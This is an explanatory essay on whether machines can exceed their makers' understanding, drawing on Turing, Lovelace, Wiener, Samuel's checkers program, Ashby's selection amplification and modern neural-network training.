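# Whether a machine's intelligence can exceed its creators' comprehension, and whether humans merging with technology could keep pace

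## What it means to understand a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do work for which people use their intelligence, such as playing chess, translating, writing software, and proving theorems. Since the first electronic computers, people have argued over whether such a machine could surpass its builders. Some have always said no, arguing that nobody can build a mind without understanding minds, or get more out of a machine than they put in. Others reply that a machine can use search or learning to gain abilities that its builders neither have nor can explain. If they are right, people may fall behind their machines, and one proposed response is to connect human brains to computers.

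Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "understand", which has several senses, and on whether one person or a group has to do the understanding. "Designer", "maker" and "creator" all mean the person or group that builds a machine or sets up its training.

### Five kinds of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a machine may be claiming any of these:

1. to know how the designer made it;
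2. to know how it works inside, that is, which internal parts and steps produce its behaviour (mechanistic understanding);
3. to be able to predict what it will do in a case nobody has tried;
4. to be able to follow the reasons for one particular result;
5. to be able to check that result, which means establishing that it is correct, perhaps without understanding how the machine found it or why it holds.

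Knowing how the designer made a thing need not bring knowledge of how it works. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, at first wanted his definition of a machine to leave room for one that engineers had got working by largely experimental methods and could not satisfactorily describe. (He then narrowed the discussion to digital computers, for other reasons.)

Predicting what a machine will do is different from knowing how it works, although writers on AI sometimes treat them as the same. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a literature review, describes interpretable systems as essentially those whose behaviour humans can predict. But anyone can predict what a calculator will show for 6 × 7 without knowing anything about its circuits. Knowing how a machine works also doesn't guarantee that its behaviour is easy to predict.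 Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. He knew every instruction in the program, but presumably even he would have had to work through them to get the answer, which is a weak form of prediction. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use a stricter standard from the philosopher of science Johannes Lenhard, under which a scientist has a practical grasp of a system when she can recognise the characteristic consequences of a set-up without doing the exact calculation, and can steer the system accordingly.

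Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program: which algorithm it follows, how its code carries out that algorithm, and what happened in one run on particular data and hardware. Her example comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where sorting procedures keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists there were considering learned procedures that sort faster, but nobody can reconstruct why these procedures classify one event as interesting and another as not.

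How far checking a machine's results can replace understanding how it works depends on the task. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the view that people can show a system is reliable without understanding its inner workings. This is clearly true for some tasks, since anyone given the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying. But Creel objects that scientists can often verify a computed result only with another computation, and then looking inside the system may be the only way to tell an error from a discovery.

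### A calculator, a chess engine, a child and an airliner

The five kinds sort familiar cases quite differently. The table takes the designer's side in each, with a parent standing in for the designer of a child. The chess engine is one of the conventional sort: its programmer has written a rule for scoring positions and a procedure that looks through possible continuations. (Engines trained by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, dispense with the hand-written scoring rule.)

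| | Pocket calculator | Chess engine that beats its programmer | Child who outgrows a parent | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it came about | Known | Known | Known in part | Known, across thousands of people |
| How it works inside | Known | Known | Hardly at all | Known only by pooling |
| What it will do | Predictable by doing the sum | Strong play, yes; the next move, often not | Roughly predictable | Closely predictable in tested conditions |
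| Reasons for one result | Traceable step by step | Traceable, as a mass of scored positions | The child's own account | Traceable by investigation |
| Checking a result | Repeat the sum | Win games; single moves only sometimes | Depends on the field | Tests and cross-checking instruments |

A chess programmer can print out everything the engine did before it moved, including the true reason for the move: of all the lines it examined, this one led to the highest score. But a player who wants a plan he could use himself will get little from the printout. Each step can be understood, but there are so many that a person can know exactly how the engine works without grasping the reasons for its moves.

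The child's case is nearly the reverse. A mother knows almost nothing about the nerve cells that make her daughter better at mathematics than she is, yet she can often guess what her daughter will do and can ask her why. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be similarly placed, largely ignorant of its inner workings but able to predict some of its behaviour. The daughter's explanations deserve some caution, however. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an argument by Zerilli and colleagues, who suspect that people apply a double standard by demanding a level of explanation from machines that humans do not always reach when accounting for their own decisions. If a parent's ignorance of neurons is acceptable, it takes a further argument to show that a designer's ignorance of circuits is not. Part of that argument may be that parents can draw on long experience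 of other people.

### One person or a firm

The airliner raises a different difficulty because its makers understand it very well as a group, but none of them understands all of it. In The Seattle Times' *The quest for simplicity* (1983), Phil Condit, who had directed engineering on the Boeing 757, estimated that a company would have to pool the knowledge of 50 to 100 selected engineers to have everything needed to design such an aircraft. Even that might be too few, he said, because many of them would rely on assistants for detail. The 757 had about 3 million parts of some 95,000 types. Its chief test pilot, asked about the laser device that tracks the aircraft's position, explained it briefly and then added: "It's sort of complicated." Pilots could still check the device's accuracy without knowing how it worked. Each aircraft carried three of them, and if all three agreed precisely on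 its position, the pilots could let them land it automatically in fog.

The same is true of older, more ordinary technology. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) quotes the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, who heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20 percent of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist, or anyone else, knew, if that included call routing, echo suppression, satellites and the company's finances.

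If "creators" means a single person, machines exceeded their creators' comprehension long ago, without dramatic consequences. The claim worth debating is about groups. A group understands a machine when its members hold the pieces between them and can bring the right ones together when a decision requires them. Members can hold the pieces but fail to bring them together, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS "Without Fully Understanding It". According to HeraldNet's *737 Max engineer didn’t know details of flight control system*, he told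 investigators he had not known that a single sensor could trigger the software, and that he learned it after the first crash, "most likely through the press". Whoever designed the software to depend on one sensor knew this, but the information did not reach the engineer before he approved it.

### More capable, or harder to comprehend

A machine is more capable than its designer at a task if it reliably does the task better. It is incomprehensible to its designer if the designer, with full access and ample time, cannot work out how it produces its behaviour. Neither property implies the other, though people tend to treat them as the same.

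A calculator is better at arithmetic than its designers, yet they can explain every step it takes. Its speed does not make it opaque. Creel notes, against an earlier account of opacity, that even a simple calculation runs too fast for anyone to follow as it happens, but anyone with the training can go through it afterwards.

A machine can be incomprehensible without being capable, as a computer running randomly chosen instructions would be. Turing remarked that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something they could make no sense of, or something that looked entirely random. Ordinary programming can also produce systems that are hard to understand, though to a lesser degree. Creel describes climate models that can be hard for their own programmers to understand, even though they involve no machine learning. Scientists have assembled these models over the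 years from many smaller ones, adding local patches whose only justification is that the whole stopped working without them.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual field. This definition covers only performance, so it leaves open whether people could understand such a system.

### How designers make a present-day AI model

The programmer of a conventional chess engine wrote down what the engine should do, but designers of today's AI models mostly set up a procedure that adjusts a large collection of numbers until the output is good enough.

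Most current models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many small units, usually in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Those weights are the model's parameters. The designers choose the arrangement of the units, called the architecture, but not the values of the weights, which typically begin as random numbers. The designers also supply training data, such as pictures labeled with the right names, and a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones.

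Training then proceeds by gradient descent: many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the measured error. For each weight the computer works out a slope, meaning how steeply the error would rise if that weight went up a little, and then applies one rule:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The designers pick the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. For example, a model might have a single weight, w, and output w × x for any input x. The training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, and the error is the square of the gap. If w begins at 1, the model outputs 2, the error is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule moves w to 2.6. The model now outputs 5.2, and the error has dropped to 0.64. One more step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Nobody typed in that value,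 which comes from applying the rule to the example.

If a model has a single weight of 3, any designer can see at once what that weight does. A real network has a great many weights, and as Stein and Raidl explain, the slope for any one of them depends on the current values of all the others, so each adjustment changes the conditions for the next. After training, the designers test the model on new data. If it does badly, they change the settings and train again, and if it does well, they normally put it to use. This testing requires no mechanistic understanding.

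The code that designers write for a language model can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (2026), fitted the whole algorithm for training and running a small language model into 200 lines, and wrote of what larger systems add that "Everything else is just efficiency." His program learns to invent names. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his post, the model has 4,192 parameters and a dataset of 32,000 names. It trains for 1,000 steps, one name at a time, by predicting each next character. The error starts near 3.3, equivalent to guessing blindly among 27 symbols, and falls to about 2.37, roughly equivalent to guessing among eleven. Karpathy can account for all 200 lines, but none of them contains a rule about which letters go together in a name. Whatever the model has learned about that is stored in its 4,192 parameters.

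Developers of commercial language models, which have billions of parameters, describe the same gap on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that Claude models learn their own strategies during training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Ingram, said of such models, "They almost grow organically." Interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal computations, has since recovered some of the strategies.

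Even the first kind of understanding is more limited here than it seems. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between ignorance of how a network learns and ignorance of what it has learned. Stein and Raidl point out that designers have everything one could ask for to understand how a network learns: the update rule, the data, the settings and the code. Yet designers still find it very hard to predict even the broad effect of a given way of choosing the starting weights, and they often resort to trial and error. Stein and Raidl argue that some of this ignorance may be permanent, because the properties that cause it are the ones that allow networks to learn at all. Their argument is about training, though, and leaves open whether people could explain the finished model.

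A trained model differs from the 757 because no person decided the values of its weights. A reader replying to the Surfing Complexity post observes that an executive who never looks at code relies on a chain of people who do, and that somewhere along it someone understands the code, or at least could recover that understanding. The reader was complaining about programmers who let language models write their software, but the complaint applies with more force to the models themselves. An engineer who does not know why a turbine blade has its shape can find the colleague who does, but no colleague knows why a particular weight in a language model has its value.

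### Three claims

The first claim in the debate is that a machine can outperform its makers. Nobody disputes this for arithmetic and chess. The disputed version of the claim covers intellectual work in general, and superintelligence is its extreme case.

The second is that a machine can exceed its makers' understanding. In the version worth testing, the makers are the whole group, with all its records and instruments, and they can no longer say how the machine works or why it gave a certain result. They might still be able to check the result, or they might lose that ability too, which would be much worse.

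The third claim is that merging would let people keep up. Merging means joining a human brain and a computer closely enough that they think or act as one system. "Keeping up" is ambiguous in the same way as the first two claims, because a merged person might match the machine's results and still have no idea how the computer did its share of the work.

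## The claim that a machine can only return what was put into it

People who doubt that a machine could outdo its makers often argue from the fact that it only follows instructions. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A machine does only what its instructions determine.
2. The instructions come from its designer.
3. Therefore nothing in the machine's output exceeds its designer.

Burck (1964) gave *Fortune* readers a popular version of this claim in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, writing that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". Hardly anyone denies this, but people disagree about whether it limits what the machine can do.

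### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

The argument usually goes back to what Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage designed but nobody ever finished building. L. F. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published a description of it in 1842, which Lovelace translated into English with long notes of her own. Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* opens with Menabrea's division of mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows invariable laws so that matter can carry it out, and a part that requires reasoning.

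In her Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, Lovelace warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths, she said, and its job was to help people use what they already knew.

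Turing quoted only the part of Lovelace's passage about originating and ordering. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* includes the next part, in which she expected the engine to influence science indirectly. People would have to rearrange mathematical truths and formulas to prepare them for the machine, and this would show the relations between them in a new light. She also thought the engine was important. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* quotes her saying that it did not belong with "mere 'calculating machines'", because it could combine general symbols. A year earlier, Prime Minister Robert Peel had suggested that Babbage's calculating machine would be worthless to science.

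Lovelace's remark is narrower than the argument people have built on it. She was describing one machine and one way of using it, in which a person works out every instruction beforehand. Even then, people can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result, which is the main reason for wanting a calculating engine.

### Turing's replies

Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written the year before that her remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn. Turing agreed, reasoning that Lovelace had seen no evidence that machines could do such things, but that this did not show they couldn't. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the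 Analytical Engine could have done so too. Turing thought this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

Turing then took up two variants of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed their teachers had planted. If a result can't be new because the person who produced it had a teacher, very little human work is new.

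The other variant is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had calculated carelessly, for instance by assuming that the voltage at one point was the same as at another. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a man, a book or a machine. His surprise is not very strong evidence that a machine can return more than was put into it, since a blown fuse can also surprise an engineer, and that shows only that he failed to foresee something.

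Turing thought people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that a mind that takes in a fact also takes in all its consequences at once. He considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone to this fallacy. People who assume this will see no merit in merely working consequences out. But minds don't grasp every consequence of what they know, so a designer can learn something new from a machine that works those consequences out, even if it followed from facts he already had.

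Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer and defied anyone to predict its replies. The program is only partial evidence against the claim that a machine can return only what was put into it. He offered it against a different argument, that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules describes their behaviour. He argued that an observer might watch a fully rule-governed machine for a thousand years without finding its rules. But that observer sees only the replies, whereas Turing had the instructions. The program therefore shows that a machine can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable to outsiders, but it doesn't show that the machine had got beyond its author.

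Learning also changes the role of a program's author. Turing proposed that people write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing one equivalent to an adult's. They could build the machine so that a punishment signal made it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal made it more likely. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. He had taught one child machine a few things himself, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

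Turing thought some readers would find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can they change? He answered that those rules never change. Learning changes lesser rules that are only temporarily valid, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. The designer writes the permanent rules, including the rule for learning, but the lesser rules depend on the machine's later experience. Someone using a computer for ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear mental picture of its state at every moment, whereas the teacher of a learning machine would mostly have no such picture. Given this, Turing wrote, the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do "appears strange".

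Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. Turing concluded that teachers would also need other channels, such as a symbolic language. The same limit gives a rough measure of how much a teacher has put into a machine. If the machine ends up knowing more than the signals could have carried, the rest must have come from somewhere else, such as its initial program or its own calculations.

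According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge argued in 1955 that programs able to identify what was significant might make good decisions even where their programmers didn't adequately understand those decisions.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), based on a lecture he gave in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May, said people should entirely reject the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He thought the belief encouraged complacency, because people inferred from it that a man-made machine must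 always remain under human control. His thesis was that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener's main evidence came from games. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the value of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the best total. A more advanced one also reviews past games, calculates which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that checkers programs of this type could become markedly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He admitted that their list of factors might be rigid, but said that people who had played them found originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He also conceded that the programs were clumsy in the end game and that the brain would remain superior at some level for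 a long time. He allowed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but feared that they would often do so too late.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program of this kind. His reply appeared in *Science* that September. In the abridged passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He said that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagreed, he argued, must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

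Samuel, whose own program had beaten him, did not believe that machines had to remain inferior to people. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He quoted the paper two decades later in the draft of a talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983). In 1962 he expected programmers to make machines that outperform people "in most forms of mental activity", and suspected that existing computers could already do so if anyone were clever enough to write the programs. He called it a paradox that people must be smarter than the machine to make it appear smarter than they are. He therefore accepted that a machine could perform better than its designer, and must have meant something else by "nothing comes out".

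### How the checkers program learned

Samuel began the program at the University of Illinois in the late 1940s to raise money for a computer. By his 1983 account, the plan, which he called naive, was to build a machine in a few months and have it beat the winner of a world championship match in a neighbouring town. Nearly two years later he had a program but still no computer, and he left for IBM. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the first version that could play a human opponent to 1952. Samuel kept improving it by hand, and then wondered whether the machine could make such improvements itself.

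Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described the answer. The game has roughly 500 billion billion possible positions, too many for any computer of the time to go through. The program therefore looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score, which was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

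The program then worked backwards, assuming it would choose the highest score at its own turns and its opponent would choose the lowest. Suppose it has two moves. After the first, the opponent can reach positions that score 5 or −2 for the program, and after the second, positions that score 1 or 2. The first move is worth −2 and the second is worth 1, so the program plays the second.

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program stored the positions it had met, with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. When a later search ended at one of these positions, the stored score already included some looking ahead, so the program in effect saw further. It saved about 53,000 positions and improved slowly, mostly in the opening and the end game. At first it had trouble winning, because it had no reason to prefer a quick win to a slow one. Samuel fixed this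 by reducing a position's value slightly for every move it lay in the future. With this "sense of direction", the program chose quick wins and delayed defeats. It became, in his words, a "better-than-average novice".

The other method, learning by generalization, adjusted the weights, and it worked like this:

1. Two versions of the program, A and B, played each other. B kept the same weights for the whole game.
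2. After each move, A changed its weights a little. The guide was the difference between its immediate score for a position and the score it got by looking ahead, which it treated as the more reliable of the two.
3. If A won, B took over A's weights, so that A then had a stronger opponent.
4. If A failed to win, the program made an arbitrary change to A's weights and tried again.

This produced a good middle game but left the opening and the end game weak. Good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable".

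Samuel wrote in his abstract that he gave the program the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that people thought had something to do with winning. He did not specify the features' weights or even their signs, so the program had to find out whether each feature was good or bad. He reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote the program in 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

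That was a fairly modest standard, as the program's later record shows. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built a much stronger checkers program called Chinook. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer found nothing in Nealey's tournament results to justify that description, and Chinook's analysis showed that Nealey had lost a drawn position through an elementary mistake. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight. In the 1967 sequel to his 1959 paper, Samuel reported great improvements but acknowledged that the program still could not outplay masters.

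When Samuel annotated the 1962 game for publication, he called the program's 25th move "Le coup de maître" (a master stroke) and declared the win certain. Chinook later showed that the move was a blunder that gave Nealey a chance to draw. Nealey missed that chance too, and praised the machine for a perfect ending. Samuel knew how his program worked and could have traced why it chose the move, but he could not tell whether the move was good.

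### Determined, known and achievable

The program's instructions, its starting weights and the games it played determined the weights it used to beat Samuel. In this sense, it returned only what was put into it. But the argument's conclusion, that the output cannot exceed the designer, also requires that the designer already knew the result or could have reached it himself. Neither follows from the fact that the inputs determined the result.

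A person can write an instruction that settles a machine's answer before the machine starts, without knowing what the answer is. An example that Turing used for another purpose shows this. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. He can tell a machine to try 51, then 52, and so on until one fits. It will stop at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81.

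Anybody could find 81 with a pencil, so the example leaves open whether a machine can reach results that its designer could not. Checkers is different because it takes far more arithmetic. The University of Alberta page includes a description of the rematch with Nealey, which says that the program took about a minute for an average move. In a minute its computer could do about as much arithmetic as a man with an ordinary adding machine could do in a year. Samuel could in principle have done the same sums by hand, but needing about a year for each move would not make him the better player.

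The second premise, that the instructions come from the designer, is also doubtful once a machine learns. Samuel wrote the learning procedure and chose the features, but the program derived the weights from games against people and copies of itself. W. Ross Ashby, another cybernetician, argued that a machine could do more selecting among possibilities than its designer had done in building it. A defender of the argument can answer that Samuel put in the procedure, and with it everything the procedure led to. That may be a good reason to give Samuel the credit, but it doesn't show that he could have produced the results himself. A teacher can likewise take some credit for a former pupil's new theorem even if the teacher couldn't have proved it.

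The same reasoning resolves Samuel's paradox. People must be clever enough to write the program for a machine that appears smarter than they are, and in that respect they are ahead of the machine, but they need not be better than it at the task. Samuel knew more than his program about how to write learning programs, but the program played checkers better than he did.

Samuel was also wrong that his opponents had to either believe in magic or deny human will. Wiener's claim required neither, because everything he called originality in the checkers programs came about mechanically, by adjusting weights. Samuel's dilemma depends on the assumption that nothing mechanical can originate anything, which was the point in dispute.

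### Whose intentions the machine carries out

Samuel's claim about intentions holds up much better. His program played to win because he had made winning its goal. Practice made it better at winning, but no amount of practice would have given it a different goal, such as sparing its opponent or learning chess. Wiener said that learning machines escape from their makers' "completely effective control", but Samuel's checkers program escaped his control only in its choice of moves.

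This is less reassuring than Samuel made it sound, because a machine can do exactly what its programmer specified and still not do what he wants. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production. He also imagined a machine that learned to conduct war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

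Samuel and Wiener were closer on this than their tone suggests. In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani had Samuel comment on a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified" and that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But he also quoted Wiener's earlier statement that machines were dangerous because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had any will of their own. Samuel commented that this conclusion was still valid. The bottle factory and the war game are examples of such shortcomings.

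The programmer need not know what the "subsidiary intentions" are, since they follow from his rules in the way that 81 follows from the instruction to search. Wiener had written in 1960 that a machine's designers lose an effective understanding of "what the real tactical intentions of many of its operations may be". Samuel could have agreed and still maintained that those intentions came from the designer, since an intention can follow from a designer's rules without his knowing it.

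Samuel was also talking about goals that a programmer has "specified in advance". He had done that for checkers, where the rules determine who has won. The designers of a present-day language model specify a loss function and supply data, but they do not write down any aims the model may acquire in training. Samuel's principle implies that such aims are the designers' own intentions or derive from them, but it gives no way to find out what the aims are or whether the designers would approve of them.

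## How search and learning can exceed the designer

Samuel's checkers program could do far more arithmetic than he could. In 1952 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer without such an advantage, leaving aside machines that win only by looking further ahead than a person can. *Bibliography* (Asaro, 1999) lists two versions of the work from that year, one in the proceedings of a Josiah Macy Foundation conference and one in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

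### Random variation and the results of games

If a chess machine relies entirely on its designer's judgement, it will reject every move he would reject, including good moves he misjudges. To play better than he does, it needs a source of moves he would not have chosen and a way to keep the ones that work. Ashby proposed generating moves by random variation and using wins and losses to select which ones the machine keeps.

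Suppose the designer of a chess machine believes that giving up a rook for a bishop is always a mistake. A machine that sometimes makes this trade and records the results may find a kind of position in which the trade helps it win more often. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* similarly says that a computer can be no better than its programmer if he lists all the good moves, but may overtake him if it works out more alternatives and remembers its successes and failures.

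In the discussion at the Macy conference, the engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do just as well.

In Ashby's scheme, the information about chess comes from the results of testing random changes, since the random numbers themselves contain none. A machine that adopted the changes without testing them would usually play worse. But if it plays an opening in two ways, a hundred games each, and wins 40 with one and 60 with the other, it has learned something about chess that its designer didn't supply.

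The point about systematic search is also largely right. A machine that went through the possible variations in a fixed order would reach the good ones eventually. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, took its variations from a table of random numbers, which is a fixed list (Ashby 1956, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*). More recent work explains why it rarely matters whether the variations are fixed or truly random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, which are fixed programs whose output no reasonably fast program can tell from true randomness. (Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.) If a reasonably fast search did noticeably worse with a generator's numbers than with truly random ones, people could use that difference to tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition.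 So a fully determined machine can do what Ashby wanted. This helps his case, because people who think a machine can't exceed its designer usually argue that its instructions determine everything it does.

If neither the designer nor the random numbers supply the improvement, it may come from the machine's environment. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* summarises Ashby's argument that a machine can show more design than its designer put into it, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment. Ashby was replying to the argument from design for the existence of God, which takes it as self-evident that a machine cannot exceed its designer in this way. His reply keeps the principle that a machine's quality has to come from somewhere, but drops the requirement that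 it come from a person.

The answer works well for a machine that plays against strangers, who know things about chess that its designer does not. It is less satisfying for a machine that plays only against itself, because its environment consists of the rules and a copy of the machine, both of which the designer already had.

### Selection amplification

Ashby returned to the problem in 1956 and proposed an "intelligence-amplifier". He noted that tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200, so society could not expect a genius to solve its hardest problems. The Romans, he wrote, could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real gain in physical power came when James Watt tapped power from nature. A workman who supplies about a tenth of one horsepower can control a thousand, and a machine that amplified intelligence by the same factor of 10,000 would give its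 user an IQ of a million.

Ashby thought that people are wrong to admire geniuses for producing new ideas, which is easy, since a long enough random sequence contains every answer. He took an equation of 13 symbols, each one of 50 possibilities, and calculated that it can be written in 73 binary digits. If the turns that air molecules make when they collide count as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce all the false equations of the same length. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones, and Ashby concluded that intelligence consists mostly of selecting.

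He measured selection in bits, with a choice among N equally likely options taking log₂ N bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then looks up Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. His one-bit selection has led to her 15.6-bit selection of the same plumber.

Ashby argued that a designer can build a device that selects from a larger range than the designer did in building it, which he called a selection amplifier. A critic could object that the secretary only did what her employer told her to do. Ashby compared this to what a medieval engineer might have said about levers and pulleys, that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. A factory stoker keeps all the wheels turning without breaking that law. He uses a little energy to lift coal into the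 furnace, and the coal releases much more when it burns. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the stoker only has to supply it for the first. In the same way, the designer only has to make the small selection that sets up the larger one.

The extra energy in the factory comes from the coal, and the extra selection in the plumber example comes from the directory. Somebody compiled the directory, and the employer could have looked up the number himself. The example shows how a small choice can lead to a large one, but not how a machine can do something its designer can't. That would require a larger selection that the designer could not have made himself.

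Ashby's Homeostat comes closer to exceeding its designer. It had four connected boxes of electrical parts, each with a needle, and its goal was to keep all four needles steady at the centre. If a bystander changed the settings so that the needles strayed, the machine tried other settings from its table until they were steady again. The table held about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which would succeed. If only one did, finding it would be a selection of about 18 bits, and if a thousand did, about 8. The machine made this selection itself, although Ashby had chosen the goal and could presumably have found the settings too by patiently trying the same list.

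### How a search can finish in time

Ashby expected people to object that such a search would take far too long, and he illustrated the objection with a chess calculation. He reckoned that if each side has ten men that can each move to one of six squares, a machine examining a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves for each side. This figure assumes that all ten men on a side move at once. In chess only one moves per turn, so there are about 60 choices a turn and 13 million sequences of four turns, which the same machine could examine in 13 seconds. But each further turn multiplies the number of sequences by 60, so his general worry was justified.

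His most important reply was that many problems can be split into parts and solved one part at a time. Suppose a solution has a thousand components and each can take a hundred values. A search through every combination would have to cover 100 to the power 1,000, which is impossible at any speed. If the search can settle each component separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second.

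Ashby also pointed out that in most natural problems a small change in the settings makes only a small change in the result, so the searcher can tell whether he is getting closer. He thought chess was unusually difficult, and a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

Gradient descent uses both properties, because the computer calculates a slope for each weight instead of trying combinations of weights one by one. The method still needs many small steps because the weights affect each other, unlike the components in Ashby's easy case.

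The speed of a search also depends on how much each answer rules out. Someone who can ask whether a name is in the first half of a directory of 50,000, then in the first half of what remains, and so on, will find it in at most 16 questions. Asking only "Is it this one?" of each name would take about 25,000 questions on average. Ashby showed that a search with yes-or-no answers cannot, in general, take fewer questions than the number of bits in the selection.

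### What comes from data, from feedback and from computation

The same is true of today's learning systems. Their designers supply the learning procedure, and the rest of the systems' knowledge comes from data, feedback on their own attempts, or computation.

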